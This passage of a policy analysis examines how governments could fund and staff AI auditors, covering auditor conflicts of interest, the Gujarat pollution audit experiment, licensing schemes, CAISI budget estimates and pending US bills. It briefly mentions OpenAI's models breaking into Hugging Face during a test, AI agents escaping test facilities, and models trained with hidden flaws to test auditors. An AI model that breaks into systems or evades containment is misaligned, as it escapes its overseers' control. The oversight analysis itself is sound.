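The investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after OpenAI commented on a draft. They stood by their findings and said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they said that when deciding what to write and redact, they considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

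Their concern was reasonable, since the public would know less if a report made every developer refuse future investigations. But a company could benefit from this restraint in reporting without asking for it. An inspector with a legal right to return would not need to worry about being invited back.

### When the audited company pays

Private auditors also have a more familiar conflict of interest, because the developers they audit pay them. If two firms can audit a developer and one has a reputation for finding serious faults, the developer can hire the other. Even if neither auditor lies, the lenient one gets more work, and the strict one has to become more lenient or close.

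Accounting has long had this problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress then restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors.

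Auditors can stay honest even when the developers they audit pay them. A developer that wants to reassure customers such as banks and hospitals has a reason to hire an auditor those customers trust, and that auditor has a reputation to protect. This works best when customers can tell good audits from bad ones, but with AI they mostly can't, because the evidence is confidential and a dangerous weakness may cause no visible harm for years.

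Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). METR's funding is already close to this, with donors that include private individuals, philanthropic organisations and AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. The British government therefore helps fund a private auditor of American companies.

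### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who reported to the state's pollution control board. In 2009 and 2010, economists worked with the board to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

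The new rules made several changes at once. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, so a factory could not choose a lenient one. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, not from the factory. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's readings at the same factory, which is called back-checking. In the second year, auditors were also paid more if their readings were accurate.

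Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors wrote down numbers that would pass.

The new rules made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met a standard. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, which is good evidence that the rules changed how auditors behaved and not just which auditors did the work.

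The factories under the new rules also polluted less. A survey team measured emissions at both groups after the second year and found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at these factories, a modest reduction compared with the usual differences between factories. The factories that had polluted most made the largest reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the board reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for extreme violations.

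The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, back-checks or bonuses, because the factories received them as a package. Gujarat made random assignment part of its regular system in 2015.

### How much of this would work for AI?

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay a compulsory fee into a fund that a public body uses to hire the auditors. With so few developers, each would pay a large share of the fund, but none could cut an auditor's fee in response to an unfavorable report.

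Random assignment is harder because there may be few qualified auditors. If only three organisations can test for biological weapons risks and one has a conflict of interest with the developer, the draw is between two. Auditors also need months to learn how a company's systems work, so a new draw every year would waste much of that knowledge. Taking the choice away from the developer probably matters more than making it random, so a regulator could instead assign an auditor for several years before replacing it, or choose one itself.

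Back-checks would need a different design too. A fifth of Gujarat's factories would be a large sample, but a fifth of eight developers is one or two. The state would do better to repeat part of every audit, for example by rerunning a fifth of the tests and interviewing some of the same employees. The auditor should not know beforehand which parts the state will repeat.

An engineer with the right equipment can measure the dust in a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but two competent teams may disagree about whether an AI model gives dangerous help to an amateur, because one was better at drawing out the model's abilities or tested a slightly different version. Disagreement between two AI audits is therefore weaker evidence that someone lied than disagreement between two dust measurements, and a bonus for accuracy would be hard to calculate.

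The Gujarat auditors could also enter the factories because the state required an audit, whereas private AI auditors mostly need an invitation from the developer. If a central fund paid the AI auditors but the company could still shut them out, they would have the same reason for restraint that METR and Redwood described at OpenAI. They would need a legal right of access as well as a different source of income.

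### Proposals to license auditors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019 and developed the idea in 2023. Under this system, the government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every developer has to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators compete to find cheaper and cleverer ways to reach the government's goal, and the government withdraws the license of any that fails.

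This would let methods improve without a new law each time. But it also lets the developer choose and pay its regulator, as Gujarat's factories did, so it depends on the government noticing when a private regulator is too lenient. If the goal is fewer car crashes, the government can do that fairly well by counting crashes. But if the goal is to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, a useless regulator and an excellent one may have the same record for years.

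The nonprofit Fathom has promoted a related idea, **independent verification organizations**, which are private bodies that a state would license to check whether a developer meets agreed safety goals. In most versions, the developer takes part voluntarily and gets some legal protection in return. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given certified developers a defense against some injury lawsuits.

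Legal protection gives developers a reason to accept an audit that no law requires, but it also makes a bad certificate more harmful. If an auditor carelessly certifies a model, people injured by that model might lose their right to compensation. Developers that want protection at the lowest cost will look for careless auditors.

Brundage and colleagues prefer a system closer to the one for accountants. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would write standards for the government to approve, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Different accreditations would cover specialties such as biology or computer security. Governments could increase demand for audits by buying AI only from audited developers, and insurers could offer those developers better terms.

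The EU has started by defining who is qualified. Its code of practice generally expects developers to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. Evaluators need significant expertise in the relevant risk, technical skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect confidential information. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified.

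The exception for developers that search for an evaluator and don't find one is practical while there are few evaluators, but it gives developers little reason to help train more. The code also lets the developer decide whether an evaluator qualifies. A public list of approved evaluators would take that decision away, but the AI Office would need people who can judge the applicants.

### What the state still has to do

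Private auditors can reduce the number of staff a government needs. If private teams ran every test and the state repeated a fifth of them, the state would need roughly a fifth as many testers as if it ran them all itself. But those testers would have to be as skilled as the private ones, or they would not know whose result to believe when the two disagreed. The state would also have to check the auditors, which is work it would not have if it ran the tests itself.

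The state would first have to set the standard. If auditors or developers decide how much help with a weapon a model may give, an honest audit may only confirm that a company met a weak target. Setting the standard does not take many people, but they need to know enough to reject an industry proposal and write a better one.

A government would also have to license auditors, and checking their degrees and finances would not be enough to show whether they are competent. Officials could base a practical exam on the experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, training a model to have a hidden flaw and seeing whether applicants can find it. Licenses would need renewing, because auditors who can find flaws in current models may not be able to find them in newer ones.

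To repeat a sample of audits, officials need the model, computing power and the auditor's full evidence. Current arrangements don't guarantee that they will get that evidence. Transluce's full report, for example, will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company but is not a public authority. Officials who saw only the redacted version could not tell whether the missing pages support the conclusion. A law could require auditors to send the full report to the regulator at the same time as the company.

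Officials should probably retest models more often than they review management. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that findings about models go out of date fastest, because models and attack methods keep changing, while a company's rules for approving a release change less often.

Finally, the state has to act against the developer or the auditor after a bad result. Punishing an auditor is difficult when there are few. If the regulator withdrew the license of one of only three biology auditors, the other two might not have time for that auditor's clients. The regulator would therefore need lesser penalties, such as fines or a ban on taking new work. It would also need its own testers, who could finish an urgent audit.

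None of the three Western bodies can yet do all of this. The EU AI Office can legally act on a bad result but has too few testers to repeat many audits. AISI has enough testers but lacks that legal power.

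## How much capacity would be enough, and how could a state build it?

Published targets for a public AI auditor range from $20 million to about $100 million a year in the United States, and from 160 to 200 staff in Brussels. Most are someone's judgement of what a serious agency would look like, and only one is clearly based on a list of the jobs the agency has to do.

In May 2026, Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis of the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, listed the tasks the Trump administration had given CAISI, mainly in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and estimated how many staff each would need. They also spoke to people at AI testing organisations and looked at AISI's staffing. IFP concluded that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything on the list. A limited version, which would run basic tests and skip many secondary tasks, would cost $26 million.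 The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 included $27 million for CAISI, close to the cost of the limited version, but officials had prepared it before Anthropic released Mythos.

IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including a $195,200 salary. Dividing the cost of each task by that figure gives the number of people it needs. IFP later gave the total as 184, which leaves 36 for leadership and support.

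| Job | Cost a year | People |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running the tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership and support | About $12.6 million | 36 |
| Overheads, outside contracts and compute | About $19.3 million | — |

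Fewer than a quarter of the staff would monitor AI and run tests. About $5.7 million would go to compute, enough for three tests that each search for a rare failure over 30,000 runs, at an illustrative price of $1.5 million per test. IFP expects a test to last for many years before it needs a major update, so that staff can move from building tests to running them. That seems optimistic, because AISI has found that tests using even last year's token limits understate what this year's models can do.

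The Action Plan also gives CAISI the job of informing policymakers and writing standards, rather than checking whether companies comply with a law. The $84 million would therefore fund a well-informed adviser, and an auditor would probably cost more. IFP called the figure a minimum in its later report on automated AI research, and added that CAISI's autonomy mattered more than its size.

Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill to write CAISI's job into law, thinks the center will need closer to $100 million a year, five times what the bill provides. He offered an amendment for the larger amount but withdrew it because no one could yet know exactly what CAISI would need, FedScoop reported. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, has recommended $50 million to $100 million.

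The highest staffing target in Brussels comes from Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act. In *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), he asked for more than 200 people in the AI Office's compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. He argued mainly by comparison, noting that the Commission had promised 200 people to enforce its law on online platforms and that Britain's institute had over 150 with no law to enforce. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, though Christoph reports this figure without the calculation behind it. The two units had 72 people in July 2026, so they would have to more than double to reach either target.

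### Counting the auditors

A rough estimate of the auditors a state needs takes only four numbers:

staff needed = developers × major releases a year × person-weeks per audit ÷ working weeks per person

Suppose five developers each have four major releases a year, and each audit takes 15 people four weeks, or 60 person-weeks. Four weeks is the usual minimum under the EU's code. Three people could cover each of the Commission's four areas of risk, and three more could read records and interview staff. After holidays, illness and training, each person works perhaps 44 weeks a year.

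5 × 4 × 60 ÷ 44 ≈ 27 auditors

These 27 would still need managers, security staff, and researchers to build the tests. IFP's plan includes 145 people in roles other than monitoring AI and running tests. The last column below adds those 145 to the number of auditors and multiplies the total by IFP's average cost per employee, about $456,000 including overheads, contracts and compute.

| Developers | Releases a year, each | Person-weeks per audit | Auditors | Whole agency, per year |
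|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 60 | 27 | $78 million |
| 5 | 8 | 60 | 55 | $91 million |
| 5 | 4 | 180 | 82 | $104 million |
| 5 | 8 | 180 | 164 | $141 million |
| 8 | 8 | 180 | 262 | $186 million |

Obernolte's $100 million would roughly pay for the deeper audits in the third row if developers did not release models more often, but they may well do so. OpenAI alone had at least five launches in 2026, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, not counting models it used only internally. The cost estimates in the lower rows are probably too low, since a deeper audit uses more computing power and a larger staff needs more managers.

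The formula is least reliable for small agencies. If licensed private auditors did most of the work and the state repeated a fifth of it, the formula would give five or six public auditors, too few to cover biology, cyberattacks, computer security and staff interviews. A state that wants to check private auditors properly needs roughly the full team of 15, even if the team is sometimes idle.

### Reviews with a deadline

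The number of auditors matters most when a law sets a deadline. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes one such bill, the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in November 2026. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to examine each model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government did not finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway.

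An agency with 27 auditors could assign 15 of them to a 60-person-week audit and finish it in 28 days. If two models arrived together, auditing both would take about 31 days, even if staff could move freely between the audits. Three would take 47 days and four would take 62, which is longer than the extended deadline. Launches sometimes coincide, as when Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models on September 22, 2026.

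The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on another proposal for review before release, wrote that the gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A company that expected a bad result could also use up the review period by answering questions slowly. Congress could prevent this by pausing the deadline while the agency waits for a company's answer, but that would not help if several honest companies finished their models in the same week.

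A law could instead forbid release until the agency approves. A staff shortage would then delay good models along with dangerous ones, and the developers, their customers and perhaps the president would press the agency to hurry. American drug reviews have shown that officials can make worse decisions when they rush to meet a deadline.

### What the bills before Congress assume

In early December 2026, three broader proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress or on their way there. They presuppose quite different agencies.

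The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, relies most on private capacity. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The government would need enough experts to judge the assessors, and a few who could quickly tell whether a reported danger was real.

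Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes such private verifiers, praised the bill in a statement published by Capitol Releases and argued that a competitive market of verifiers would keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. The Institute for Security and Technology doubted the need for such a market. It wrote that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. The estimate of 27 auditors supports the institute's view, because private verifiers would have to recruit roughly the same people and the state would also have to supervise them.

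The SAFE AI Act is still an outline. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, want civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act would also place government evaluators inside the companies, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Keeping six evaluators, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, at each of five developers would mean 30 people on site and about 35 staff in total to cover leave. They would know each company well but would need support from specialists. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, which leaves some time to hire.

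Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Transformer reported that the bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It would need more public capacity than the other two because the agency would have to reach a defensible decision on every covered model, including the harmless ones.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would need far fewer testers because the Department of Homeland Security would step in only after an incident. But officials would depend on companies to report incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill also counts an incident only if it happens outside structured testing and involves a system the company offers to others. The bill was a response to OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, but it might not have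 covered that break-in, because the models were in a test and at least one was unreleased.

Any of these bills that does not pass by early January will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both majorities are short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by Trump, who has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

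### Ways to build capacity, and what they cost

Raising auditors' pay would cost relatively little. An extra $150,000 a year for each of 27 auditors would come to about $4 million, or 5 percent of IFP's budget, and NIST can already pay senior researchers more than the usual federal maximum. Slow hiring may be harder to fix. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposes exempting more posts from the ordinary hiring rules and creating a reserve of technologists who would work for the government without interrupting their private careers. The reserve would bring in people with current knowledge, but a reservist employed by a developer would have a conflict of interest, since they would be auditing either their employer or one of its rivals.

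Short tours of duty create a milder version of the same problem. If every auditor stayed for two years, an agency of 27 would have to replace 13 or 14 people a year, and many of them would leave for the companies they had audited. A permanent core of perhaps ten could keep the records and remember past promises while the others came and went.

The government can also borrow staff. American agencies can lend employees to one another without charge and bring in university researchers for a fixed period. This costs CAISI little, but the lender may want its people back when several models arrive at once. IFP thinks such loans would provide too few people to staff even the limited version of the center.

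IFP also wants CAISI to send its own staff into the companies, which would help those staff learn what to ask for. They would need to rotate, because they could come to see risks as their hosts do, which happened to some bank examiners. IFP suggests less wisely, in the same report, that CAISI sign contracts to support developers' safety research, for example by subsidising computing power. CAISI would then be auditing work it had paid for, and a bad finding would embarrass both CAISI and the developer.

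A **levy on developers** could pay for all of this. If five companies split the $84 million equally, each would pay $16.8 million, which is less than 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a national authority that would license AI companies and be funded by their fees (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). The agency could come to need the industry's goodwill, as the FDA does whenever it renegotiates its drug fees. Congress could reduce this risk by fixing the levy in law, with no expiry date and no promises in return about how fast the agency will work.

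Donations would be worse, because companies can stop donating after a report they dislike. IFP supports a bill to create a foundation through which companies and charities could pay for fellowships and joint projects at NIST. The foundation should not pay for anyone who tests the companies' models. IFP itself says that CAISI's core work would still need money from Congress.

Public computers and secure buildings cost more and take longer. IFP's budget has no separate line for a secure testing site, though its later report recommends a prototype government facility for protecting model weights. Jayapal's framework calls for isolated government laboratories, where developers could not watch the tests and AI agents would find it harder to escape. But the government would have to buy chips from the same few suppliers as everyone else, and it would probably need the developer's engineers to get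 a model running properly. The laboratory would also become a target for thieves.

Compulsory access costs the least money because it mainly requires lawyers and people who know what to demand. It also means the agency no longer depends on a company's goodwill to see its models. However, the company still writes most of the records and can challenge a demand in court. An agency that gained this power before it had testers would collect many documents without the staff to assess them, so it makes sense to hire a core team first.

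### Sharing the work with allies and with machines

The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea belong to an international network that is developing shared methods for testing AI. If three of their institutes each spent 60 person-weeks auditing the same model, the total would be 180 person-weeks. It would fall to 84 if one did the full audit and the other two each repeated a fifth of it. The institutes could take turns doing the full audit, or each could specialise, with one leading on biology and another on cyberattacks.

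Each country would then depend on the others' honesty and willingness to share. A finding about weapons may rest on secrets the lead institute cannot share. The reported American request to keep new models from AISI shows that an ally can stop cooperating at a bad time. Each country should therefore keep enough staff to judge the others' work and run the most urgent tests alone.

AI tools could save more time than allies. Auditors have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem honestly or a faulty question tripped it up, and software can do much of the first reading. If tools halved the work of an audit to 30 person-weeks, the first estimate would fall from 27 auditors to 14. But the developers use the same tools to build models faster. If they also doubled the number of releases, the saving would disappear:

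5 × 8 × 30 ÷ 44 ≈ 27 auditors

The best tools also tend to come from the companies under audit, and these tools make mistakes, as METR's investigators found at OpenAI. An agency could have two models from different developers, neither from the company under audit, read the same records, and have a person check a random sample. The agency would then be less likely to miss what one model misses, though models trained on similar text may still miss the same things.

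### The case against a large agency

One objection is that a large agency would slow down useful products. Four weeks is a long wait for a model that could help hospitals find security holes in their networks, particularly if attackers can already get something similar. More staff would shorten the queue, as more reviewers sped up American drug approvals, but would not shorten the audit itself by much. Governments could partly address the delay by letting developers give a model early to people who defend important systems, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, while the audit continues. Reviewers could also do less when a new model differs little from one they have already examined.

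Regulation may also favor established companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff. Most current proposals try to avoid this by exempting small firms. The Kill Switch Act, for example, would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and that have earned an operator at least $500 million in a year. The objection is much stronger against Jayapal's plan, which would require even small AI companies to get a federal charter. But exempting small firms carries a different risk, since one of them could build a dangerous model cheaply.

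The established companies are also helping to write the rules. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Under the bill, registered outside evaluators would review developers. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge, and only if it could foresee imminent harm that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Requiring a judge's approval is a reasonable protection against officials who act from spite or favoritism, which American developers had some cause to fear in 2026. But the department could hardly produce evidence good enough for a court at short notice without strong testers of its own. If the testing center stays small, a developer that supports the bill would be accepting a power the government could seldom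 use.

The most serious objection is that someone could capture or misuse the agency. IFP, which wants a bigger CAISI, also warns against creating a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. A president could use a well-funded testing center to delay models from a company he dislikes and approve those from a friend's company. More money alone would not prevent this. A budget of $84 million instead of $10 million would not have made CAISI any freer to refuse when the White House told it to stop publishing.

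Keeping CAISI small doesn't prevent misuse. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models apparently had little to do with the testers' findings. A government without experts can still give orders, but it has less evidence to base them on. Legal protections would do more, such as a fixed term for the director, a duty to publish results with dangerous details removed, and a right for developers to appeal. Congress could attach these to the next increase in CAISI's budget. Support already extends well beyond people who usually favor regulation. In June, City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argued in *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) that CAISI had the right focus but needed more capacity.

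An agency can also receive money faster than it can spend it well. The EU AI Office has already missed a much smaller hiring target, and a center that tried to grow from fewer than 85 people to 184 in one year would probably make some bad hires. Congress could approve the full budget but release it in stages, as the center shows that it can find planted flaws in test models and complete audits on time. The first stage would have to fund a full team of about 15 auditors, because a smaller team could fail those trials just because it lacked a biologist.
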